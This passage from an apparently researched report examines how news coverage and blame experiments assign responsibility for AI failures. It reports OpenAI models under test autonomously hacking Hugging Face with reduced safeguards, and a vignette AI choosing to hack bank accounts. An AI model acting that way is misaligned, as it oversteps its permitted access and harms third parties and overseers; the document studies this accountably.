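Industry is held responsible more often than any other group, in 44.6 per cent of claims, but this figure overstates how often anyone blamed a company. Half of the 132 claims directed at industry came from people in industry, and in 37 of the 132 the speakers were talking about themselves. The definition of responsibility covers future duties as well as past faults, so a manager who promises safer robots counts in the same way as a critic who blames the manager for an injury.

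Brantner and Saurwein's coding scheme also lists only people and organisations as potentially responsible, so a coder who read that "the algorithm discriminated against applicants" would record a risk but no responsibility claim. The risk they found most often was "shortcomings of the technology", in 162 articles. Articles that describe a failure as automated are probably among those that mention a risk and hold nobody responsible. The study can't show how many there are, because that group may also include articles that don't describe a failure, such as predictions of job losses from automation.

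A news report can name a responsible party and still leave out much of what accountability requires. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' research summary *Media coverage of risks and responsibility in the automation debate* notes that news reports often leave other parts of a responsibility claim implicit, including the norm that applies. A reader may learn that a platform (the "actor", in Bovens's terms) is responsible for its algorithm without learning which rule it broke or who could hold it to account (the "forum").

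### What the larger studies count

Studies of AI news have grown much larger since then, but most record the topics of articles and not whom they blame. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used software to sort 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo by vocabulary into 14 groups, with labels such as "A.I. & Healthcare" and "A.I. Weapons". The group on governance grew from two articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, so questions of regulation became more prominent.

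This method is poorly suited to finding out who gets the blame, because the software compared how often each noun, verb and adjective appeared and ignored word order. It could not distinguish "the company misled the model's users" from "the model misled the company's users". Nguyen and Hekman warn that writing about AI as if it were a person "opens the path for deflecting questions about accountability", but the warning comes from their discussion of earlier research, not their own counts.

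*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles and sort them by type. Half of the articles described harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. About 7 per cent described existential risks, a category that included losing control of AI systems and AI acting against human interests.

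That 7 per cent is the closest these studies come to counting stories about AI acting on its own. The count is rough, because the category also covers human extinction and GPT-4o's labels often differed from the human coders'. If it is even approximately right, "rogue AI" was a minor theme of risk coverage less than two years before the Hugging Face intrusion. It doesn't measure how often the other 93 per cent describes AI as acting alone, which a writer could just as easily do in a story about a biased hiring tool.

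More recent work has the same gap. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares the lessons that news stories draw about AI and finds that North American coverage emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration. But a story that warns readers about "what AI might do next" may not put pressure on anyone in particular, because it can leave out a company's decisions as completely as a story that celebrates its product.

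*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) assigns responsibility for documented incidents using the researchers' own rule. The researchers asked 153 workers and 193 developers what traits an AI system should have when it performs each of 84 tasks. They attributed an incident to developers if the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want and developers had deliberately designed. For example, workers might want a practical tool for drafting reports and get an imaginative one. Because the rule is explicit, other people can check the result, which they can't do with a journalist's judgement. However, the developers surveyed did not necessarily build the system that failed, and the people who did may have had other intentions.

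### Who answers once a story is out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harms and near misses involving AI. Its founders were inspired by aviation, where professional investigators write detailed reports on failures so that the whole industry can learn from them, but the database has no investigators of its own. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the common criticism that news reports contain too little technical detail to help engineers prevent future failures. They used the database to study who was held responsible for past failures.

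Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that were in the database on 10 March 2025. The entries listed an alleged developer and deployer where known, so the researchers could sort the incidents by whether these parties were known and whether they were the same. Two of the researchers also sorted the victims into eight groups, such as users, employees and the general public, and checked each other's labels. Finally, they read the 638 reports on incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one "response", a tag meant for public, official statements by a developer or deployer.

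The same organisation developed and deployed the system in almost 45 per cent of incidents, and large technology companies were involved in 68 per cent of those. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5 per cent of all incidents, so reporters usually had somebody to question.

Very few of those parties gave a public account of their own accord. The editors had tagged only 163 reports (3.4 per cent) as responses, covering just 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the 163 did not meet the editors' definition of a response. Most of these were reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments a company gave because a journalist or regulator asked. Their paper gives the number that did qualify as "5 out of the 64 reports" in the results section and 5 of 163 in the discussion. The correct total must be 163, because 5 of 163 is 3 per cent and 5 of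 64 is nearly 8 per cent.

Even the official statements explained little. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a report by the operators of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google's admission that its Gemini chatbot was "missing the mark" after it generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. According to Richards and colleagues, the organisations said they intended to learn but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

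The comments that journalists obtained by asking often passed the blame to someone else:

- After a report accused Sports Illustrated of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that the articles came from an outside supplier. The supplier had given an assurance that "all of the articles in question were written and edited by humans".
- When a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

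Both statements may be true, but a publisher chooses its suppliers and can check their work, and the option to adjust a medical model doesn't explain why it performed worse than advertised. Without reporters' questions, there might have been no explanation to examine in either case, although a reporter who gets a poor answer can only publish it.

#### Incidents without a known culprit

Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer make up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which one known organisation was both developer and deployer make up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable party does not make accountability more likely, and that people may demand it more when there is nobody to blame.

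Four-fifths of the incidents without a known party involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. In 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had been circulating. Parents organised, the police investigated, and a 14-year-old student campaigned in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The editors tagged 21 reports on this case.

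The comparison rests on small numbers. Twenty-nine per cent of 48 incidents is 14, while the rate across the whole database would have given four or five. The shortfall for companies that deployed their own systems is about six incidents. An unknown developer also can't issue a statement, so every response the tag records in those incidents came from somebody else. The high figure for deepfakes therefore shows that the public demanded action, but not that anyone accounted for their conduct.

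The effect of the missing culprit is also hard to separate from the effect of the type of harm. Sexual images of schoolchildren would cause outrage even if everyone knew who had made them. Comparing deepfakes by known and unknown people would be a better test. Still, the Westfield case is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers will act only if a story names a culprit. But the missing culprit may affect whom they act against. Richards and colleagues note that lawmakers focused almost entirely on the person who makes the images, and the debate over deepfakes paid little attention to the social media companies whose services help that person stay anonymous.

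The paper's other comparisons are suggestive at best. After Tay offended its users, Microsoft published a blog post, but when Microsoft harmed another organisation in a later case, it began an official inquiry within a month. The paper presents this as tentative evidence that organisations get better answers than individuals do. Microsoft's responses could have differed for many other reasons, including what it had learned in the years between the two incidents.

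#### What the database leaves out

These percentages cover only failures that a news outlet reported and somebody then submitted to the database, so they don't describe AI failures in general. News outlets prefer surprising and controversial events, so a chatbot that praises Hitler is much more likely to appear in the database than a benefits system that quietly rejects valid claims. Almost all the reports are in English.

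The people who submit reports also shape the collection. Most have submitted only one, but a handful have submitted hundreds. One of these frequent submitters told Richards and colleagues of searching for more reports on an incident only until new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of reports on an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much attention the incident received. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, which may reflect the interests of a small team of editors more than anything about the product.

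These biases probably make companies look more responsive than they are, if companies are more likely to comment on failures that have already embarrassed them. The biases have less effect on comparisons between similar incidents, which is why Richards and colleagues rely on those comparisons.

### Tesla crashes and repeated failures

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, driving in "Autopilot" mode, failed to detect a white truck crossing its path. The crash became public only at the end of June, when Tesla published a blog post titled "A tragic loss" that said Autopilot was in a "public beta phase". Jack Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* uses official investigations and online discussions among Tesla users to study what people learned from the crash. It is an in-depth study of one case and does not count how news stories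 assigned blame.

Stilgoe identifies two ways a manufacturer can be left out of such an account. People tend to blame the unintended results of new technology on "human error", so the user is held responsible, or they treat the machine's decision as something nobody can explain. He warns that deep learning, in which software works out its own rules from data, could become "a form of codified irresponsibility" that lets companies avoid both liability and learning. He also notes that crash investigators avoid the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

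Journalists do not always accept these accounts. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and noticed that reporters were more willing to criticise the company when its cars had hit emergency vehicles. After a Tesla on Autopilot struck a parked police car in California, one article observed that this was the third such collision and asked "why Tesla is allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta". One crash could be the fault of an inattentive driver, but a series of similar crashes suggests a problem with the system. Richards and colleagues give this example of the pattern but no count, so it's unclear how many journalists reasoned this way.

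### Headlines about the Hugging Face intrusion

None of these studies covers the July 2026 intrusion, but a few headlines show how early reports presented it. Four appeared on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's post: Moon's *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (2026) in Engadget; Palmer's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine; Underhill's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* (2026) in eSecurity Planet; and Selane's *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* (2026) in The Citizen, a South African newspaper. The headline of CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) goes on to describe the hack as "by OpenAI model". These five reports and the Axios, NPR and ITPro reports discussed earlier make eight in total.

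| Report | Grammatical subject and main verb | Who or what did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | OpenAI says | "one of its models" |
| Moon, Engadget | OpenAI admits | "its models" |
| Palmer, Infosecurity Magazine | OpenAI claims | "its AI models" |
| NPR | OpenAI blamed | "its AI models gone rogue" |
| Underhill, eSecurity Planet | OpenAI AI models breach | The models |
| Selane, The Citizen | Rogue AI models exploited | The models |
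| CBS News | Hugging Face's CEO calls | "OpenAI model" |
| ITPro | Hugging Face's CEO calls for | "OpenAI attack" |

OpenAI is the subject of four of the eight headlines, but only as the source of a statement. Seven of the eight describe the models as doing the hacking. Only ITPro's "OpenAI attack" connects the act directly with the company, and that wording may just save space. No headline mentions the reduced safeguards or a decision by anyone at OpenAI, although Underhill's "During Security Test" does tell readers that the models were being tested.

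However, all eight name OpenAI, so a reader would know whose models these were, which "rogue AI hacks company" would not have told them. These are mild automated framings that mention the company as the owner of the models or the source of the news but leave out its decisions.

The verbs also convey different degrees of trust in OpenAI. "Says" is neutral, "claims" hints at doubt, and "admits" implies that OpenAI had something to confess. NPR's "blamed" puts the most distance between the report and OpenAI's account, because it presents the rogue models as the company's explanation, which readers can reject.

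Some of the text that accompanied the headlines emphasizes OpenAI's role, and some emphasizes the models' autonomy. The summary published with Underhill's article attributes the story to OpenAI, which the headline does not, but adds that the models acted "autonomously". CBS News mentioned Hugging Face's chief executive in its headline, but its summary has the strongest automated framing of the group: a model under test at OpenAI "went rogue and hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own". Moon's summary calls the models "the culprit", a word people normally use for a guilty person. The link to Palmer's article contains a shorter version of the headline in which OpenAI itself did the hacking.

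Longer articles covered decisions that the headlines left out. Axios, NPR and Straight Arrow all reported the reduced safeguards or quoted critics of them, and Straight Arrow put its doubts in the headline. The press as a whole did not simply accept the "rogue" account. But much of the criticism came from outside experts reporters called, so people who read only the headlines would have missed most of it.

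Eight headlines can't establish how the press in general covered the intrusion. All are in English, most date from the first two days, and they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from just under half to nearly all of the coverage, at 95 per cent confidence. Later stories may also differ, because OpenAI changed its description of the incident. It first treated the incident as mainly a security issue, but by September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it blamed "misaligned strategies".

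The models did carry out the intrusion, so making them the subject of the verb was accurate, and careful reporters use "OpenAI says" to introduce claims they haven't confirmed. The headlines therefore don't show that reporters were protecting OpenAI or copying it. A researcher would need to compare these stories with coverage of failures that involve no AI, such as a bank's faulty software update, to find out whether AI companies get unusual treatment. If those headlines also present the company as announcing what its system did, the pattern comes from the habits of news writing and has little to do with AI.

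## What wording does to blame in experiments

Headlines that describe OpenAI's models as doing the hacking may change whom readers blame. Psychologists test for such effects by describing the same event in different words to different groups and comparing whom each group blames. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented stories followed by questions.

The results look contradictory, partly because researchers have measured different reactions that are easily confused: blaming the AI more, blaming the company less, and feeling less outrage about the harm. Any of these can occur without the others. A juror can blame a chatbot heavily and still want its maker to pay for everything. A company gains little when people blame its software unless they also blame the company less or care less about the harm.

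### Fires, costumes and car crashes

The best-known experiment on agentless wording concerns a restaurant fire, not computers. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 people a story in which the fire started when a diner, Mrs Smith, caught her napkin on a candle. In the agentive version she ignited the napkin and toppled the candle, while in the non-agentive version the napkin ignited and the candle toppled. Both versions mentioned Mrs Smith and described the same accident, but readers of the agentive one blamed her more and thought she should pay about 247 dollars more towards the 1,500 dollars of damage, an increase of 36 per cent.

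In a second study, Fausey and Boroditsky told participants how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith, and the wording still changed the amount they wanted her to pay. A third study, with 589 people, used an event that many of them already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. People who read that he tore her costume set fines 53 per cent higher than people who read that the costume tore. The wording made a difference even to those who watched the video.

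Such large effects from small changes in grammar suggest that an AI lab benefits when a report doesn't mention its staff. However, "the napkin ignited" leaves readers with nobody else to blame, whereas after reading "the model hacked a company" they can blame the model. They might do so, which would protect the lab even more, or they might ask who was in charge of the model.

Reports of road crashes are a closer match, because "a pedestrian was hit by a car" mentions the machine instead of the driver. *Does News Coverage of Traffic Crashes Affect Perceived Blame and Preferred Solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) gave 999 people one of three versions of a crash report. One version focused on the pedestrian, one focused on the driver, and the third added that the crash was one of many in the area. Readers of the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more.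 Readers of the third version put more blame on circumstances such as road design, and were more willing to support safer streets.

The version with the other crashes is encouraging for journalists who report that an AI product has failed in the same way before, as some did with Tesla. But readers know that an ordinary car has a driver, so they can easily tell who is missing from the description. Guessing who is missing from "the model went rogue" is much harder, because it may be a dozen people in several departments.

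### Describing an AI as a tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for 432,500 dollars, which started an argument about who deserved the credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge similar cases, describing the AI to some as a tool and to others as an agent. People who read about an agent gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had built it, and less to the artist.

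The artist in this experiment resembles the user of an AI system, and the technologist resembles the developer. If people judge AI failures the same way, describing a model as an agent would reduce the blame on the user and could increase the blame on the developer, which is the opposite of what critics of automated framings fear. But an artwork is very different from a break-in, and readers may have few settled ideas about who makes an AI portrait.

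A much larger test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that wording had almost no effect on blame. In it, 815 adults in the United States read seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-sounding or plain language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was in several short stories. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed.

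The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so a null result can be evidence of no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on the responsibility assigned to the user, the developer or the AI. For the texts about language models alone, it favoured no effect for the developer and was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

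To check whether a few pages of reading could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave 97 of the participants articles about AI catastrophes instead. This group became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so reading could change opinions within a single session. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they gave users and developers. People's views on who is responsible for an AI's mistakes may be more stable than their views on whether AI is dangerous.

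This near-null result is compatible with Fausey and Boroditsky's large effects because the two experiments changed the wording of different things. Fausey and Boroditsky changed the description of the accident that people judged. The AI experiment changed the wording of the background reading, and the stories about harm did not depend on which version people had read. It therefore tested whether a way of talking about AI affects how people judge the next failure they hear about. Ranking three parties is also a coarse measure, because someone who blames a developer slightly less will usually still give it the same rank.

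Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, came closer to testing a typical company excuse. In the last of their three studies, 538 people read about a hospital whose AI system gave a patient with worrying symptoms low priority. Some also read that the system had learned which patients to put first without explicit rules from its developer. This detail made no difference to how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the hospital.

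The extra sentence barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, so most readers either missed the point or didn't believe it. This suggests that a single sentence is a weak way to persuade readers that nobody programmed the decision. The experiment can't show whether the excuse works on readers who do accept this.

### Adding a developer to the story

Another way to study an automated framing is to start with a story that leaves out the developer, then add the developer. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) did this with an invented crime. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. In other versions, Brown orders the hacking, or the AI chooses both the goal and the method. Participants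 rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less.

| Version of the story | Blame of user | Blame of AI | Blame of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.8 | 47.5 | not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.8 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in the story |
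| User orders the hacking, developer knew of the danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money, developer did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When the story in which the AI chose to hack included the developer, people blamed the developer more than anyone else. Average blame of the user fell from 49.7 to 36.4, while blame of the AI hardly changed. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against a responsibility gap, since participants readily blamed a company even when the AI had chosen the crime. They also suggest that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans.

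The high rating for the developer is the more reliable of these results, but the story said that the developer had not done enough security testing and that experts thought such tests could have anticipated the failure. A story that only named the company that built the system might have produced much less blame. The rating therefore shows that readers who know about a developer's negligence don't let the AI's autonomy excuse it.

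The drop in blame of the user is less certain. The two averages come from separate studies with different participants, whose average age was 38 in one and 46 in the other. The later text also no longer mentioned that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, and it added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. Carro and Lagnado had also run a version with neither the campaign nor the developer, in which 50 people gave Brown an average blame rating of 45. Compared with that version, his blame fell by less than nine points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. In their statistical test, blame of the user did not fall significantly more than blame of the AI. When Brown ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not lower his blame.

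A further study casts doubt on the idea that only another human can take blame away from the user. Carro and Lagnado left the developer out again and described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Blame of Brown fell to 28.2, lower than when they added the developer. This comparison has some of the same weaknesses, but it raises the possibility that describing the separate roles of a model, a harness and a set of tools in an AI failure leads readers to blame the people involved less, simply because it gives them more things to think about.

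### Blame leakage

A court can't order a chatbot to pay damages, so if jurors think the AI deserves some of the blame, that share has to go to somebody else. It could go to the company that deployed the AI, the user or even the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, call the shift of blame away from the deployer "blame leakage". In their stories, the company that deploys the AI also developed it.

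The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss and divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so far more often when its deployer had contributed to the harm. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37 per cent of their answers about a case where it deleted a shop's data, compared with under 10 per cent for a case where a man ignored its advice to consult a doctor before dieting. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame the AI in the cases, so blaming a machine doesn't seem to depend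 on thinking of it as a person.

The jurors' written reasons show how blaming the AI can protect a company. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the shop's data and gave its maker no separate blame, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror, who had read the same facts, also blamed the AI but pointed out that it could act only within the limits its deployer had set.

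#### One division worked through

In one of the four cases, an author emails his unpublished novel to some friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system and asks for feedback. The company behind the system trains it on users' uploads unless they opt out, and the system later reproduces long passages for strangers, who post them online. The author's publisher cancels a $100,000 deal.

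Three jurors initially divided the fault the same way, assigning 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. They disagreed widely about where the AI's 15 points should go.

| | Author | Company | Editor | Author collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

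The juror in the top row treated the AI's fault as the company's and moved all 15 points there, so there was no leakage. The juror in the middle row divided the 15 points among the other parties in proportion to the fault each already had. The company started with 40 of the 85 points that did not belong to the AI, so it received 47 per cent of the 15, or about seven points. The leakage was the other eight points, of which two went to the author and six to the editor.

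The juror in the bottom row cut the company's share from 40 to 30 per cent, even though removing the AI had left 15 extra points to hand out. The author's share rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10. This juror seems to have reassessed the whole case without the AI.

The last column of the table assumes a common rule under which each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the author could collect everything except his own share from the company alone, which would be $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000. That rule protects him if the editor can't pay, but he still loses money when a juror moves the AI's fault to him.

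#### How much blame leaked

Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. This figure is the most likely to be misquoted, because it depends on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. It therefore includes the juror in the middle row, who only kept the proportions the same. There are good arguments for the assumption, since employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes, but a juror who rejects it isn't necessarily excusing the company.

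The stricter measure counts blame as shifting to the victim or user only if that party's share rises by more than proportional rescaling would explain. This happened in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), with blame shifting only to the victim in ten, only to the user in thirteen, and to both in three. This is better evidence that removing the AI as a target can leave its deployer with less than its original share of the human fault. Some of the shift is probably noise, because people who answer a question twice rarely give the same numbers, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

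The experiment shows what may happen when people who already blame the AI have to choose a legal person to blame. It doesn't measure the effect of describing a failure as automated, because all the jurors read the same story. A law that forbids defendants from blaming the AI would not prevent leakage on its own, because the jurors in this experiment blamed the AI without any defendant suggesting it.

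### Outrage and damage to the brand

The clearest evidence that companies are blamed less for automated failures comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which either a person or an algorithm discriminated against women. Participants, who included tech workers and members of the public, felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

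The researchers attribute this to motive. People are angry at a sexist manager partly because the manager is prejudiced, and they don't think an algorithm is. Companies also got less credit for reducing inequality when an algorithm had done it, so participants were not simply lenient towards technology companies. They seem to have treated the algorithm's results, good or bad, as weaker evidence of the company's character.

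This reaction is reasonable up to a point. An algorithm doesn't hate anyone, and a company that unknowingly used a biased one is less wicked than a company that told its managers to reject women. But the absence of malice doesn't help a woman who loses a job to a biased algorithm, and outrage often makes an employer check its methods. Less outrage could therefore delay repairs, even if people judge the company's motives correctly.

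Lima and colleagues compared a discriminatory algorithm with an ordinary one, whereas Bigman and colleagues compared it with a discriminatory human. In Lima and colleagues' study of hiring, 209 participants read that an AI system had rejected a software developer called Taylor. Participants blamed the AI's developer and the employer more when the system's stated reason was that Taylor was a woman than when it cited her lack of experience or gave no reason. Blame of the AI itself did not change significantly. This seems to conflict with Bigman and colleagues' result, but both can be true if a sexist algorithm makes people angrier than a routine rejection does, and a sexist manager makes them angrier still.

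Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found across eight experiments that people responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a human had. They saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so held it less responsible for the harm. The brand lost some of this protection when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, dealt with customers directly, or did a job that called for subjective judgement.

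Those exceptions cover most of what a modern chatbot is and does. A bank whose old-fashioned software miscalculates a fee may well get some sympathy by calling it an "algorithm error", but a company whose human-sounding chatbot insults a customer probably gets less. OpenAI's description of its models as "hyperfocused" could even have been a public relations mistake if it led readers to imagine something with a mind.

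The brand research may also not apply to companies whose main product is AI. A customer can forgive an airline for a bad algorithm because the airline's business is flying. Amazon blamed its cloud outage on a person, although the brand research suggests that customers would have been more forgiving if it had blamed its AI coding tool. But Amazon also sells that tool, so it had the tool's reputation to protect too.

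Both sets of studies varied who made the mistake, not how the same mistake was described. If an algorithm did discriminate, a company that says so is telling the truth, and people respond to that truth with less anger. The findings are more worrying when people and software both contributed and the company can choose which to emphasise. Bigman and colleagues' results then give most companies a reason to emphasise the software, but they don't show that readers would be misled.

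### Why studies disagree about blaming the AI

Some studies find that people blame an AI less than a human, some find that they blame it more, and some find no difference. Differences in whom the AI is compared with explain much of this disagreement.

In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, people blamed the AI much more than the user, but the user had only asked for money, while the AI had decided to hack the bank. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human, Henry Brown, decided to hack the bank, people gave him a blame rating of 93.9, about 20 points more than they had given the AI for the same decision. A writer could therefore use the first comparison to claim that people blame AI more than humans, or the second to claim that they blame it less.

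Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, made the comparison more directly. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater around a farm. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. People blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot less than either when the pollution made many people ill, but more when heavy rain had diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt, at least if the robot had known about the pollution.

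Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for the human who is really responsible. If so, describing a failure as automated would protect a company less after a disaster, which is when it most needs protection. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers asked only about Jarvis and not about the farming company that used the robot. Participants may have shifted blame from the robot to that company, or they may have assigned less blame overall.

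The meaning of "responsible" causes further confusion. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each, based on real decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. In one, the AI or human gave advice, and in the other, they made the decision. People blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree for the same task, but gave the human more of the duty to carry out the task properly and watch over it in future. They seem to have been willing to blame a machine for what it had done while still expecting a person to put things right.

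The results also depend on how researchers measure blame. Mock jurors had 100 points to divide, so any point they gave the AI was one they could not give anyone else. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, and their average blame ratings for the user, the AI and the developer add up to 187. Only separate scales can show whether people who blame the AI more also blame the company less, because a fixed total builds in that trade-off.

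Lima and colleagues used separate scales in their 2023 studies and found no trade-off between blaming a machine and blaming its developer. People who said the machine was at fault blamed its developer slightly more than others did. However, Carro and Lagnado cite research by Joo (2024) in which people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. People who blame an AI therefore sometimes excuse the humans involved, but blaming the AI is not proof that they do.

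Average blame scores also hide disagreement among participants. Lima and colleagues read participants' reasons for blaming or not blaming the AI in all three studies. Of the 993 usable answers, 417 cited the AI's part in the decision, and the participants who gave them tended to blame the AI about as much as its developer and user. Another 174 rejected the idea of blaming software at all, and those participants assigned the AI almost no blame. An average score in the middle of the scale may therefore describe hardly anybody, and two studies can get different results just because one recruited more people who find it absurd to blame a machine.

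### Blame outside the laboratory

Most participants in these experiments were American or British adults paid to take surveys on websites such as Prolific. The mock jurors all had university degrees, and they decided alone. On a real jury, someone who says the AI's maker "wasn't directly involved" may have to defend that opinion to the other jurors.

Nobody in a vignette experiment has actually lost a job or a book deal, and participants give up nothing by being generous with an imaginary company's money. A little evidence suggests that thinking about money would not change their answers much. In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim got any compensation or whether one defendant could owe the whole sum. An on-screen calculator showed the result. Fewer than 4 per cent of the answers then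 crossed the threshold that changed the outcome. But the money was still imaginary, so this is better evidence about whether people adjust their verdicts to change who pays than about how they would judge a real company.

Participants also usually read one text once, while a person who follows the news may see hundreds of headlines in which an AI "decides" or "refuses". The researchers who tested human-sounding language note that an effect too small to find in a single session could build up, or could matter because so many people are exposed to it. That possibility is a reason to run longer studies, but so far it is not evidence of harm.

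The biggest difference between experiments and real incidents is what readers know. In an experiment, everyone gets the facts from a narrator they have no reason to doubt. Carro and Lagnado's participants read about the hacking and the developer's inadequate testing in the same few paragraphs. People who read about the Hugging Face intrusion in July did not yet know about OpenAI's missing monitors. A wording experiment holds the facts constant so that only the language can explain the result. But a company that describes a failure as automated can also leave out facts, and readers can't blame anyone for a decision they don't know about.

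## How blame falls on the nearest human operator

When an automated system fails, the person operating it is easy to identify and may have been filmed, while the public often can't see the company's decisions. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator tends to take the blame, even if they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

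### Elish's argument

Elish starts from the fact that many people control an automated system, at different times and from different places. Designers choose what the instruments display, managers decide how much to spend on maintenance and staff, regulators set standards, and the operator takes over when the automation disengages.

Law and habit still place responsibility on the human at the controls. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, although software does most of the flying. Certification has a similar effect, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when a handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

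People are also bad at taking over in an emergency. Pilots who mostly watch instruments pay less attention and lose some of their flying skills. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish wrote that people consider automation safer than humans until something goes wrong, and then expect the human to be the safer one. The operator takes the blame, and the technology looks faultless. This can happen without anyone planning it, which is why Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat.

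### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. A backup supply was blocked because workers had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

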